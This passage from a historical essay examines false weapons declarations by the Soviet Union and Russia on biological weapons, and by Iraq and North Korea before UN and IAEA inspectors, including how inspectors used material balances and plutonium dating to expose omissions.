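American and British specialists visited Soviet sites for the first time in January 1991, going to four Biopreparat institutes. Pasechnik had told them what to look for. According to the CISSM slides, their hosts still lied about what the visitors were seeing. Gorbachev's government did not admit to the programme after the visits, and Boris Yeltsin was the first to acknowledge it officially, in 1992. But the denial was much harder to maintain once foreign experts could compare a defector's description with the actual rooms and equipment.

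In return for the visits, Soviet officials insisted on the right to visit American facilities. Britain had opposed this reciprocity from the start, and Leitenberg counts it as a growing problem for the two Western governments from 1991. It let Soviet officials turn an investigation of their own conduct into a dispute about access to American laboratories. The January visits did not include the Soviet defence ministry's own institutes, although the ministry's general staff directed the military part of the programme.

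### Did the United States convince Moscow that it was cheating?

Soviet officials told their scientists, each other and eventually Bush that the United States had a secret biological weapons programme. American agencies had encouraged this belief. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons research to mislead Soviet scientists. After November 1969 a double agent also passed on the claim that the United States had secretly kept its offensive biological programme after renouncing it. The FBI and the army had not told other agencies, but the National Security Council and the CIA found out in 1971 and had the operation stopped by the middle of that year, months before the treaty was ready for signature.

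The false claim reached Moscow in the two years before the Central Committee approved the expansion. Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the operation "a horrendous mistake" in their 2012 history. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, they thought the operation might have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the United States had never stopped its own programme, and that this belief gave the Soviet programme impetus. The CIA analysts in 1982 did not mention the operation, but they also thought Moscow's behaviour was probably not entirely cynical and rested partly on an assumption that other countries deceived as well.

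By 2014 Leitenberg had concluded that the operation did not affect the Soviet decision. The Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 don't mention it, and neither does any account of the scientists' 1971 memorandum or the decision that followed. None of the former officials and scientists he interviewed had heard of it. Soviet intelligence also never identified a place in the United States where such a programme could have been operating.

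The later papers don't mention an agent's reports from 1970, which is weak evidence because officials writing in 1986 had little reason to discuss them. The papers that would settle the question date from 1971, and nobody outside Russia has seen them. Very few people would have seen an agent's reports, and perhaps Leitenberg could not interview any of them.

Other evidence supports his conclusion better. The United States invited Soviet ministers to visit its biological weapons sites after converting them to other uses, and the ministers were dismissive. Leaders who seriously feared a hidden American programme would have had good reason to accept, even if they expected to see only what their hosts wanted to show. Soviet leaders also knew that their own government had invented such charges against the United States. Since 1949 it had accused the Americans of using biological weapons, most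 famously in Korea, and Central Committee papers from 1953 show that the Korean charges were fraudulent. The decision can also be adequately explained without the American operation. Biologists wanted money, the military saw a chance to gain an advantage over a country that had just given up its biological weapons, and the treaty had no inspectors. The operation may have made the decision easier to defend within the leadership, but the programme would probably have expanded without it.

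A belief that the Americans were cheating would not excuse the Soviet declarations. It might explain why the leadership wanted the weapons, but the officials who denied having them knew what their own institutes were doing. The treaty also allowed the Soviet Union to respond by complaining to the Security Council or withdrawing.

Lower-ranking staff often did believe that the United States had a biological weapons programme. KGB officers occasionally briefed the institutes on the American threat without ever producing evidence, but most of the staff had no means of checking. Alibek wrote that he believed in the American programme until December 1991, when he toured former weapons sites in the United States as part of the Soviet return visit. He found no sign of a programme there, and he defected the following year.

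## Russia's partial admission of 1992 and what followed

In September 1991, while Soviet officials were still denying that they had a biological weapons programme, the BWC's members agreed that every state should declare any past programme. Russia, which inherited the Soviet Union's place in the treaty, filed its declaration in 1992, admitting an offensive programme but leaving out large parts of it. The United States and Britain spent the next four years trying to learn the rest.

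### Form F

The new declaration was Form F of the CBMs, and its wording appears in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Third Review Conference* (1992). Each state had to say whether it had run any offensive or defensive biological research and development programme since 1 January 1946. For an offensive programme, it had to give the dates and summarise the work, indicating whether this had included production, testing, turning agents into weapons, stockpiling, and destroying the agents and weapons. For a defensive programme, it had to summarise the fields of work, such as vaccines and protective equipment, "with location if possible".

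States did not have to give quantities, list the microbes they had used or name the organisations involved, and the form requested locations only in its defensive part. A government could therefore complete the offensive part in a paragraph. David Kelly, a British weapons inspector, called the form "too minimalist" in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002), because nobody could use it to judge how large a programme had been or whether a state had fully disarmed. It also gave readers very little to test. The Soviet whaling returns contained thousands of lengths and dates, and patterns in the false ones showed that they were false. Readers cannot check a short prose summary without figures for such patterns or test it with a material balance.

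### What Yeltsin admitted, and what the return left out

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the programme in 1992 under pressure from Washington. According to Leitenberg, Yeltsin admitted that it had continued until March of that year. In January he had promised the American president and the British prime minister, John Major, that he would abolish it and dismiss the officers who ran it. On 30 January he and Major signed a declaration, kept in the John Major Archive, that reaffirmed their countries' "strong commitment" to the BWC. By Russia's own later account, the illegal programme continued for at least another month. Yeltsin did not dismiss the officers, who had advised him that January to continue the programme.

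On 11 April Yeltsin signed Decree No. 390, which Russia later cited to the United Nations as part of its law against biological weapons. The decree banned any programme that breached the treaty and put a presidential committee in charge of enforcement. *Russia Biological Overview*, by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that many of the officers who had directed the Soviet programme gained control of both the committee and Russia's biological defence work.

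Russia sent its Form F to the UN in the same year, but the public could not read it. Jenni Rissanen, an analyst who followed the talks in Geneva, wrote in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (2002) that the declarations were still not publicly available ten years later. Outsiders therefore know the return mostly from other people's accounts, which describe its gaps in more detail than its contents. It is fair to infer that the return admitted an offensive programme, because in September 1992 the American, British and Russian governments agreed to discuss exchanging information on past offensive programmes "not recorded in detail" in their UN declarations. This wording implies that the declarations had recorded them in some form.

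According to NTI, the return omitted Biopreparat, the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk and the work on genetically engineered weapons. The last omission is the most serious. Form F covered programmes and did not clearly require a state to report an accidental leak, and a state could describe its offensive research without naming the agency that did it. But genetic engineering had been a main reason for expanding the programme in the 1970s, so a summary of offensive research that left it out was false by omission. NTI adds that generals who wanted the programme to continue were reportedly responsible for the gaps. If so, the return was falsified, even though the president may have wanted an honest one.

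### The Trilateral Statement

In the summer of 1992 another defector told the British that offensive work was continuing despite Yeltsin's decree. On 22 August the British foreign secretary and the American deputy secretary of state protested to Moscow. Their concerns included the Institute of Ultrapure Preparations in St Petersburg, where Pasechnik had worked before he defected. Officials from the three countries met in Moscow on 10 and 11 September and produced a joint document known as the Trilateral Statement, which the US State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992) prints in full.

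Russia said in the statement that it had stopped offensive research, dismantled "experimental technological lines" for producing agents and closed its test site. It also said that it had halved the staff of its military biological programmes and cut their research money by 30 per cent. According to the statement, Yeltsin had ordered an investigation of the St Petersburg institute, and Russia would clarify what it had written on Form F.

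Russia also agreed to let the United States and Britain visit any non-military biological site at any time. The visitors would have unrestricted access and could take samples, interview staff and make recordings, as long as they respected commercial secrets. After the first visits in Russia, Russian experts would make comparable visits to American and British sites.

The three governments promised much less for military sites, creating a working group to "address" reciprocal visits to them. Leitenberg writes that Russia committed itself to open the Defence Ministry's facilities, but the governments' text supports only a commitment to negotiate about them. The difference mattered because no foreigner had yet seen the ministry's laboratories.

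American officials welcomed the statement but did not fully believe it. Dybvik (1992), in *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program*, quotes a State Department spokesman who was convinced that Yeltsin's government was sincere. A senior official told the same reporter that "we do not accept all that's been claimed", and doubted that the Russians at the talks knew everything that had happened over twenty years. The official also left more confident that the Russian military was obeying its civilian leaders, a judgement that later events did not support.

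### How the visits ended

The visits began before the statement and went in both directions, as Kelly's account shows.

| Date | Visitors | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | American and British | Four Biopreparat institutes |
| December 1991 | Soviet | Three former US weapons sites and a vaccine contractor |
| November 1992 | American and British | Institute of Ultrapure Preparations, St Petersburg |
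| October 1993 | American and British | Pokrov and Berdsk |
| January 1994 | American and British | Omutninsk and Obolensk |
| February 1994 | Russian | Two Pfizer sites and a US animal disease laboratory |
| March 1994 | Russian | Evans Medical, Liverpool |

In a parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1994), a British minister also counted five Russian sites visited after the statement, but dated the October visits to September.

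The November 1992 visit was the investigation Yeltsin had ordered. A commission of senior Russian academics was supposed to question the institute, but the American and British observers asked the questions while the commission watched. The commission concluded that the institute was doing nothing wrong at that time. The observers thought the inquiry superficial and were frustrated by the kind of work still under way there.

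At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk the visitors saw large production plants in hardened buildings, chambers for testing airborne microbes, and space for lines to fill weapons. All of this dated from after the treaty's ban took effect in 1975. Kelly says the visits confirmed what intelligence agencies had believed but produced no "smoking gun". The rules limited what the teams could find, because Russian officials defined a site by its legal boundaries. Visitors could not enter a neighbouring plant that belonged to another organisation unless they gave up one of their four permitted sites. The teams reported only to Washington and London, and their reports were still classified in 2002, so Russia's denials were never tested against the evidence in public.

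Soviet officials had begun insisting on reciprocity late in 1990, and this did more harm as time went on. Russian teams chose Pfizer's plants at Groton, Connecticut, and Vigo, Indiana. The United States had built an anthrax factory at Vigo in the Second World War, and the teams found equipment from the 1940s there. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that it admitted the teams only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened, and the episode alarmed the rest of the American drug industry. Evans Medical, which had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops, handled its visit comfortably with help from government advisers.

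Kelly thought that the British and Americans should have resisted reciprocity more strongly, though he acknowledged that it kept the process going. Access may have depended on reciprocity, since the directors of secret institutes had to explain to their staff why foreigners were walking through the laboratories.

In April 1994 the three sides met in London to discuss rules for visiting military sites. The proposals limited a visit to two days and required both sides to agree its objectives in advance. The Americans and British gave a confidential account of their own former weapons programmes, and the Russians gave nothing in return. They made a presentation in Moscow that autumn, but it fell well short of what the other two expected. A brief meeting followed in London in October 1995. The last recorded step was a letter that Yevgeny Primakov, the Russian foreign minister, sent in April 1996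 to Warren Christopher, the US secretary of state, who did not answer it.

Leitenberg blames the Russian negotiators, who he says ran the talks "into the ground". Kelly agrees that Russia was unwilling to account for the programme, but adds that two Western governments had turned their attention to other problems with Russia that they thought were easier to solve. The two accounts are compatible, because a government that wants to keep something hidden can often succeed by negotiating slowly until the other side loses interest.

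### The sites that opened and the laboratories that did not

Western funding gave foreigners more access to former weapons institutes than the Trilateral Statement did. American and European programmes paid to convert them to civilian work, and foreign scientists became familiar with the institutes whose research they funded. Between 1997 and 2009 the United States spent almost 800 million dollars on such biological projects in the former Soviet republics, about 100 million of it in Russia, according to NTI. Leitenberg considers that these programmes gave assurance that the institutes of Biopreparat and the agriculture ministry were doing legitimate work.

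That assurance varied by site. In 2004 the US Government Accountability Office reported that a lack of Russian cooperation had hindered the Pentagon's access to sites other than two Biopreparat institutes, Vector and Obolensk. Kelly, writing in 2002, still had concerns about parts of Biopreparat. He also pointed out that Obolensk had changed its work because it was short of money, which is a weaker guarantee than a decision to disarm.

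The Defence Ministry's laboratories stayed closed. Leitenberg counts three, usually listed as Kirov, Yekaterinburg (formerly Sverdlovsk) and Sergiyev Posad. NTI adds a fourth, an institute of military medicine in St Petersburg. Senator Richard Lugar, who had helped create the American aid programme, travelled to Kirov after hearing that he might be let in, but officials turned him away at the last minute. In 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the aid agreement, so the West lost much of its access to the civilian sites as well.

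### Recognising an incomplete admission

The 1992 return shows that a state can confess to a serious breach and still file a false report. An incomplete confession is in some ways harder to deal with than a denial, because one good piece of evidence is enough to refute a denial, but someone who doubts a confession has to show that the state left something out. A confession also earns trust, as the American comments of September 1992 show.

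Even so, there were several signs that Russia had not told everything, and some of them were visible to people without access to intelligence.

The most reliable way to check the declaration was to compare it with an event that outsiders had established independently. In 1994 Meselson and his colleagues published a study that traced the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak to a military laboratory. An account of the programme that omitted that laboratory's anthrax was plainly incomplete, whether or not Form F strictly required the information.

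In a September 1992 statement, Russia promised to investigate an institute that belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation missing from the return Russia had filed that year. The statement described the production lines as "experimental", while the defectors and the historians who used their evidence described full-sized factories on standby for war. Neither document gave figures for what Russia had tested and produced, or for what became of it, though a state that closes a test site and dismantles production lines should be able to provide them.

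A third sign was the behaviour of the people responsible. The Americans and British had given Russia's representatives a full account, but the Russians did not give an equally full one in return. Officers from the old programme controlled the body that was to oversee its end. The institutes had also misled visitors before. In January 1991, technical staff at Vector admitted to smallpox research, but senior officials then contradicted them. Ken Alibek, who had helped receive those visitors, later confirmed the deception.

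These signs show that the account was incomplete, but not what it concealed. Closed laboratories could mean that a weapons programme continued, that officers wanted to hide an old one, or that the army kept its defensive research secret, as the US Army does with some of its own. In their history of the programme, as the Federation of American Scientists summarises it, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the situation "ambiguous and unsatisfactory" and allowed that it might be better than people feared.

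### Accusations since

The American judgement has changed several times. The State Department said in one report, covered by RFE/RL, that Russia "continues to maintain" an offensive programme, and the Russian Foreign Ministry replied a day later that Russia strictly observed the treaty. In 2010 the department found no sign that Russia's dual-use research, which can serve both medicine and weapons, had an illegal purpose. By 2013 it was calling the purpose unclear. In 2021 it again firmly accused Russia of having an offensive programme in breach of the treaty, and it has repeated the accusation in later reports.

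The department has not published evidence that would let outsiders judge these changes. The public case rests mainly on the closed laboratories and on forms that, in the words of the 2013 report, "have not satisfactorily documented" what became of the Soviet programme. Analysts also cite a 2012 article in which Vladimir Putin listed "genetic" weapons among those Russia should develop. Leitenberg found this extremely troubling, partly because nobody in Moscow withdrew or explained it. But one ambiguous word in a list is weak evidence of a programme. The forms and the closed laboratories justify suspicion about the past but do not establish whether Russia has a programme now.

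Russia denies having any stockpile or illegal work. After its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, it accused the United States of sponsoring banned research in Ukrainian laboratories, claiming to have captured documents that proved it. *The BTWC Confronting False Allegations And Disinformation* (2023) describes how Russian officials built up a dossier of more than 300 pages and took it to the UN Security Council three times in three months. In September 2022 Russia called a formal consultative meeting of the treaty's members, the second in the treaty's history, but failed to persuade them. It then became the first state to lodge a complaint with the Security Council under Article VI. In November two members of the Council voted for Russia's proposed inquiry, three voted against, and ten abstained.

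The 2023 paper treats the charges as manifestly false. It also explains that the accused could never finish answering them because Russia kept adding new ones. No state can prove that it has no undeclared activity anywhere, and an accuser can exploit this as easily as a state that is cheating. Inspectors with a right of access might have settled particular charges, but the BWC has no inspectorate.

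### The protocol that failed and the talks since

Efforts to create such an inspectorate came closest to succeeding in 2001. Under the draft protocol, states would have declared the facilities most relevant to the treaty. Inspectors would have visited these routinely and investigated at short notice when another member raised a suspicion. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin had jointly called for a legally binding protocol in 1998 (American Presidency Project). Observers knew that the United States disliked the draft, but few expected it to reject the whole negotiation (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau 2002, *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*).

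*The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination* (Dando and Whitby, 2024) quotes Ambassador Donald Mahley's objections to the protocol. He said that the traditional methods of arms control did not suit biological weapons, and that the protocol would neither improve verification nor do much to deter cheating. He also said it would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

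The trilateral visits give some support to the first of these reasons, since experts who toured former weapons plants with a defector's description to guide them still found no conclusive proof. But they worked under rules that Russia had helped to write, and they did find features that contradicted Russia's account. The worry about business secrets goes back partly to the same visits, because Kelly lists the reaction of Pfizer and its industry association among the causes of the American decision. He thought the visits were unlikely to have harmed commercial interests, and Evans Medical's experience suggests that a prepared company can handle such a visit.

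Supporters of the protocol replied that Mahley had judged it by the wrong standard. A group at the University of Bradford, whose papers Dando and Whitby review, argued that it was meant to build confidence gradually by producing more and better information about relevant sites, so it could be worth having even if it missed some violations. Mahley conceded in 2010 that senior American leaders had never made the protocol a priority, and that officials who criticized other countries' proposals had not worked out alternatives.

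The American rejection led to a stalemate of about twenty years, during which, Dando and Whitby note, some states that had seemed to stall in the 1990s became keen advocates of verification. Russia, for example, used its *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Questionnaire* (2014) to ask the other members whether they would support a binding protocol even if some states stayed out. Such advocacy is hard to interpret because a government can safely campaign for inspections while another is certain to block them. Russia's campaign is therefore weak evidence of whether it would have opened Kirov.

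The United States softened its position at the review conference of December 2022, saying that members should explore possible verification measures. The conference set up a working group that may discuss anything, including verification and legally binding rules, but it achieved little else. The members could not agree on a review of how the treaty was working because Russia blocked any mention of its failed complaints in the final document. Dando and Whitby wrote in late 2024 that rapid progress was unlikely. The group's programme runs until the next review conference, due in 2027, and the treaty still has no system of verification.

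In the meantime, members still exchange the CBM forms. About half have sent one in recent years, up from a third or fewer around 2003. Before the 2022 conference, Russia proposed adding a form on military biological work that states do abroad, according to a statement reposted by Embassy Life. The idea is reasonable in itself, and it was aimed at the American-funded laboratories in Russia's neighbours.

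## False weapons declarations tested by inspectors: Iraq, North Korea and Syria

Iraq, North Korea and Syria all gave false declarations to inspectors who had the right to check them, whereas nobody had the right under the BWC to check what Soviet officials wrote. The inspectors detected much of the falsehood, but it took them months in North Korea and years in Iraq and Syria, and they never resolved some of it. Because of Iraq's early lies, hardly anyone with the power to act on its largely true 2002 declaration believed it.

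### What Iraq had to declare

In April 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War, UN Security Council resolution 687 required it to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. Iraq had fifteen days to declare their locations, amounts and types. A new United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) would verify the declarations and then supervise the weapons' destruction, and the IAEA did the same work on Iraq's nuclear programme. Iraq could not freely sell its oil until the Council agreed that it had complied, so it had a strong reason to appear disarmed whether or not it was.

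UNSCOM's final accounting, circulated by two ambassadors on the Council in *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (Türk and van Walsum, 1999), records that Iraq decided immediately after the resolution to keep two thirds of its operational force of banned missiles. By the end of 1991 inspectors had concluded that Iraq's declarations were incomplete. The Council had meanwhile demanded a "full, final and complete disclosure" of every banned programme, and over the following years Iraq submitted one document after another under that title.

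In March 1992 Iraq admitted that it had held back a considerable number of weapons, but said it had secretly destroyed them the previous summer. Destroying them in secret was itself a breach, because the resolution required international supervision. Inspectors also now had to verify weapons that, if Iraq was telling the truth, no longer existed.

Part of the new account was also false. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed 89 missiles, but the true number was 83. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (October 1995), the inflated figure seems to have hidden undeclared tests and Iraq's efforts to build its own missiles. For much the same reason, the Soviet whaling ministry had reported fin whales that nobody had killed. Iraq had imported a known number of missiles, so it had to account for any it had used in secret tests. It could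 count them among the destroyed missiles because no inspector had watched the destruction.

### Seventeen tonnes of growth medium

Until July 1995 Iraq denied ever having a biological weapons programme. It admitted only to a small military research project, which it said had employed ten people and produced ten papers before closing in 1990. Inspectors could not refute this by visiting the laboratories, because equipment for growing bacteria looks much the same whatever the bacteria are for, but they made more progress by counting what Iraq had bought.

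Laboratories feed bacteria a powdered mixture of nutrients called growth medium. Iraq acknowledged that a state importing agency had bought very large quantities of it in 1988, supposedly for hospitals that use it to identify infections. The inspectors set out this account in April 1995 in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation*.

| Growth medium imported in 1988 | Tonnes |
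|---|---|
| Imported | 39 |
| Still in store, under UNSCOM's monitoring | 22 |
| Unaccounted for | 17 |

This material balance lacks a figure for what Iraq had used. By Iraq's figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year of all such media. At that rate, the 1988 imports would have lasted about 195 years, although the manufacturer guaranteed them for only four or five. Even if the hospitals had used only these imports from 1988 to 1994, they would have consumed at most 1.4 tonnes, leaving more than 15 tonnes unexplained.

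Iraq said the large order had been a mistake. It said that officials had sent the missing 17 tonnes of growth medium to provincial hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork, after the Gulf War. By its account, none had gone to places without riots, such as Baghdad. Iraq supplied documents to show that a health ministry store had received the medium, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

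The details did not fit a hospital order either. Hospitals buy growth medium in packs of up to a kilogram because it spoils soon after opening, but this medium came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The order left out the types hospitals use most and included types suited to growing anthrax bacteria and the bacteria that make botulinum toxin. The health ministry kept buying its usual small packs throughout. After the riots, nobody tried to resupply the affected hospitals, though plenty of the same medium remained in store.

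Other purchases also suggested a biological weapons programme. Iraq had bought a dryer that could turn bacteria into particles of 1 to 10 micrometres, a size suited to a weapon but not to the pesticide Iraq said it was making. Iraq denied trying to order virulent anthrax strains, but the supplier confirmed the attempt. At Al Hakam, supposedly an animal feed plant, the designers had put an expensive air filter on the animal house. When inspectors asked for the ventilation plan of a second building there, Iraq said the page was lost.

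The balance did not prove that Iraq had made weapons. Seventeen tonnes of powder could in principle have spoiled or been stolen, and the inspectors claimed only a "high risk" that Iraq had used some of it to make agents. But Iraq had to explain the figures, and the inspectors could test each explanation.

UNSCOM did not attempt a balance until autumn 1994, when it reviewed all its information, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Earlier that year, one inspection report had cleared Al Hakam because it lacked proper containment, and had concluded that UNSCOM now knew all there was to know about Iraq's biological work, according to a former official's account in a chronology by CBW Events. Inspectors who visited the site had accepted Iraq's account of it, and the doubts that mattered came from import records and suppliers.

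### The summer of 1995

Iraq would not discuss biological weapons until the missile and chemical questions were closed, and in June 1995 they nearly were. The United Nations' *Ninth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995) expressed confidence that UNSCOM had a good overall picture of Iraq's chemical weapons programme and that the programme's essential elements were gone. The evidence included a check on Iraq's account of VX, a highly lethal nerve agent. Iraq said it had buried one of the main ingredients, and inspectors found the pure chemical in samples from the pits, which were about the right size.

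On 1 July Iraq admitted, in a short oral presentation, that it had run an offensive biological programme and produced warfare agents in bulk, but it denied putting them into weapons. Iraq changed its position because the inspectors had made its earlier story untenable and because, Iraqi officials said, the June report was positive enough to make disclosure worthwhile. On 4 August Iraq delivered a written "full, final and complete" disclosure along the same lines.

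The United Nations report of October describes a strong suspicion that Iraq had adjusted its new figures for agent production and medium consumption to account for the missing 17 tonnes. Iraq could see from the published balance what total its new figures had to reach. Inspectors have to show a government a discrepancy to ask about it, but this also helps the government make its next false declaration more convincing.

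On 7 August General Hussein Kamel Hassan, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes for long periods, left Baghdad for Jordan. Iraq's leaders had to assume that he would tell the inspectors whatever he knew. Within a week they invited UNSCOM's chairman back, and on 17 August they withdrew the disclosure they had submitted thirteen days earlier. They now said that Iraq had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents just before the Gulf War.

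On 20 August, as the chairman was leaving for the airfield, an Iraqi general suggested that he stop at a farm that had belonged to Hussein Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, the chairman's team found boxes of documents, more than half a million pages in all, mostly about the nuclear programme. Iraq had said for four years that it had destroyed all such documents.

The documents overturned the June assessment. Iraq had said that it made VX only in a laboratory, between April 1987 and September 1988, and gave up because the product was poor. The documents showed that the programme ran from at least May 1985 to December 1990 and produced VX on an industrial scale. Iraq also admitted making 65 tonnes of choline, which it used only for VX and which was enough to make about 90 tonnes of the agent. It had never declared at least 100 million dollars of purchases for its main chemical weapons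 site. The claims that inspectors had tested at the burial pits were correct, but Iraq's wider account was false and far from complete.

Iraq blamed Hussein Kamel, saying that he had ordered technicians to hide information without the knowledge of Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister. He may well have given such orders. But Iraq later acknowledged that a "high authority" had told the directors of weapons sites in 1991 to pack up their most important papers for the security services, so it is hard to believe that the concealment was his private scheme. It also outlasted him. In September 1997, when inspectors asked why Iraq had kept missiles after promising to give them up, Aziz ordered his experts, in front of UNSCOM's chairman, not to discuss it.

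### When even the officials were guessing

Iraq made new disclosures, which UNSCOM also rejected. In December 1995 the United Nations (1995) recorded disappointment that they were "not close" to what was needed. Iraq's account of its 25 biological warheads illustrates the difficulty inspectors faced by then.

| Iraq's account of the warheads | Botulinum toxin | Anthrax | Aflatoxin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
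| September 1995, original version | 15 | 10 | 0 | 25 |
| October 1995 report | 13 | 10 | 2 | 25 |
| Later formal disclosure | 16 | 5 | 4 | 25 |
| July 1998 | 5 | 16 | 4 | 25 |

Iraq last changed its declaration of biological warheads in 1998, when it revised two of the three figures. It didn't change the number filled with aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes liver cancer. Iraq had declared five anthrax warheads, but laboratories found traces of anthrax on the remains of at least seven. Iraqi officials then proposed sixteen, a figure that one of them attributed to mathematical reasoning combined with the laboratory results. Iraq also cut its declared number of biological bombs from 166 to 157 to match a diary that someone had found, and reached the new total by reducing the number of aflatoxin bombs from sixteen to seven.

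UNSCOM said that the changes cast doubt on everything Iraq had declared about filling weapons. Inventing figures to fit the evidence makes a government look guilty, but Iraq acknowledged that its numbers for the bombs were guesses. Officials had destroyed weapons in a hurry on oral orders, and their colleagues had hidden or burned the records, so they might not have been able to give a correct account even if they wanted to. To outsiders, an honest reconstruction would have looked the same as a new falsification.

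### North Korea's single separation

The IAEA found a false declaration in North Korea much faster than in Iraq, which was still revising its accounts. North Korea had joined the NPT in December 1985, but its agreement with the agency took effect only in April 1992. On 4 May it submitted an initial report listing its nuclear material, and inspectors began work that month.

According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990. A reactor creates plutonium inside its uranium fuel. To separate it, operators dissolve the used fuel in acid and extract the plutonium chemically, which leaves highly radioactive liquid waste. North Korea said it had done this with some fuel from its small reactor at Nyongbyon, in a nearly finished plant it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. It presented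 the plutonium, about 90 grams, and the waste to inspectors, who sampled both.

By July 1992 the samples conflicted with North Korea's declaration. The plutonium matched neither the waste nor the history that North Korea gave for the fuel.

Plutonium has several isotopes, and the longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of the heavier ones. Anyone who knows how long the fuel was in the reactor, and at what power, can calculate the mixture it should contain. When plutonium is separated from a batch of fuel, a little always remains in the waste, and it should have the same mixture as the separated plutonium. If the two differ, the separated plutonium or the waste came at least partly from other fuel.

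Samples can also show when someone last purified the plutonium. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into a different element, americium-241, at a steady rate, so that half of it has gone after about 14.3 years. The chemical process that extracts plutonium removes the americium. From that day new americium begins to build up, and its ratio to the remaining plutonium-241 acts as a clock. Ignoring the very slow decay of americium itself, after *t* years:

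americium-241 / plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

A plutonium sample has about 5 atoms of americium for every 100 of plutonium-241 one year after purification, about 10 after two years and about 16 after three. If North Korea had separated all its plutonium in a single campaign in 1990, every sample should have dated to that year.

The method makes plutonium look older than it is if the operators left some americium in it. A mixture of two batches gives a false date between the two, so analysts learn most from tiny traces in places where batches have not mixed, such as inside the sealed boxes where technicians handle the material. According to published accounts of the agency's work, such traces pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The agency's formal report omits these dates and the measurements behind the inconsistencies it lists, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

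Inspectors could not tell from the samples how much plutonium North Korea had made, because a speck can reveal the date of a batch but not its size. The agency warned that the missing amount could be "grams or kilograms". The total volume and content of the waste could have narrowed this down, because they reflect how much fuel the operators dissolved.

### The inspection North Korea refused

The IAEA suspected that two undeclared sites at Nyongbyon held nuclear waste. In September 1992 its officials briefly visited one, apparently a single-storey building under military control, and later received information that it had a basement they had not seen. North Korea refused a second visit, saying that the site was military and that the agency was using information from a third party, meaning chiefly American satellite photographs.

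According to the IAEA, a mission to Pyongyang in January 1993 explained that the agency could not confirm North Korea's declaration or judge its completeness without samples from the sites. On 9 February the director general, Hans Blix, formally requested a special inspection, a long-standing power that the agency had never used to look for undeclared material. On 25 February the agency's governing board called the access essential and urgent and asked Blix to report back within a month. North Korea responded by citing a joint military exercise by the United States and South Korea, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT.

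On 1 April the board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had refused access, which left the agency unable to verify that no material had gone to weapons. The board did not find that North Korea had made bombs or that its declaration was false. A state that shuts inspectors out can therefore avoid proof of falsification, though not suspicion. The Security Council took up the case on 11 May. According to a United Nations paper, thirteen members voted for a resolution, and China and Pakistan abstained.

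North Korea later said, in a document circulated by the United Nations (1995), that solution from a basic experiment in extracting plutonium had gone into the waste tank, that it had told Blix so in May 1992, and that the agency had presented unconfirmed inconsistencies as established fact. This might account for a mismatch between the waste and the plutonium, but it does not explain why the plutonium failed to match the declared history of the fuel it supposedly came from. If North Korea was telling the truth about the waste, samples from the two sites would probably have helped its case.

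The question was never settled. In 1994 North Korea emptied the reactor without letting inspectors record where each fuel rod had been, which destroyed the best remaining evidence of how often it had replaced the fuel. It left the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

### From declared material to undeclared activity

The cases of Iraq and North Korea changed what nuclear inspectors did. Iraq ran a large secret uranium enrichment programme in the 1980s while the IAEA regularly checked its declared material and found it all in place. The North Korean case showed that sampling and outside information could expose an omission, but that the agency's only means of pursuing one was a special inspection. This amounted to a public accusation, which a government could treat as a hostile act.

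Some of the remedies needed no new treaty. The agency began wiping surfaces in nuclear plants and analysing the dust, because particles of enriched uranium or plutonium are very hard to remove completely. It also made more use of satellite images, trade data and information from governments.

Wider access required the states' consent, and in May 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. Besides its nuclear material, a state that adopts it declares its uranium mines, its research on the fuel cycle even when that involves no nuclear material, its factories for parts such as enrichment centrifuges, its exports of specialised equipment, and the use of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors may visit, normally with 24 hours' notice, to check for undeclared material or resolve a question, and they may take samples. Because they routinely visit states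 that nobody suspects, a request to visit does not imply an accusation.

The longer declaration also makes cheating harder. A hidden enrichment plant needs uranium, equipment, staff and buildings, and the protocol requires a separate declaration for each. A state hiding a plant must keep these declarations consistent with each other and with foreign trade records, rather than just leave the plant off a list.

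The Additional Protocol is still voluntary, so a state with something to hide can decline it or stop applying it. North Korea never had one in force. Where a protocol is in force, the IAEA can reach its "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities, but this is still a judgement based on finding no evidence to the contrary.

### The denial that was largely true

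By the late 1990s UNSCOM had managed to account for nearly all of Iraq's imported long-range missiles.

| What became of the 819 imported missiles | Number | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Used before 1980, for example in training | 8 | Iraqi documents |
| Fired in the war with Iran | 516 | Iraqi documents, partly confirmed by others |
| Used in tests | 69 | Iraqi documents, partly confirmed by others |
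| Fired in the Gulf War | 93 | Iraqi documents, nearly all confirmed by others |
| Destroyed under supervision, 1991 | 48 | UNSCOM watched |
| Destroyed in secret, 1991 | 85 | Remains of 83 engines dug up |
| Total | 819 | |

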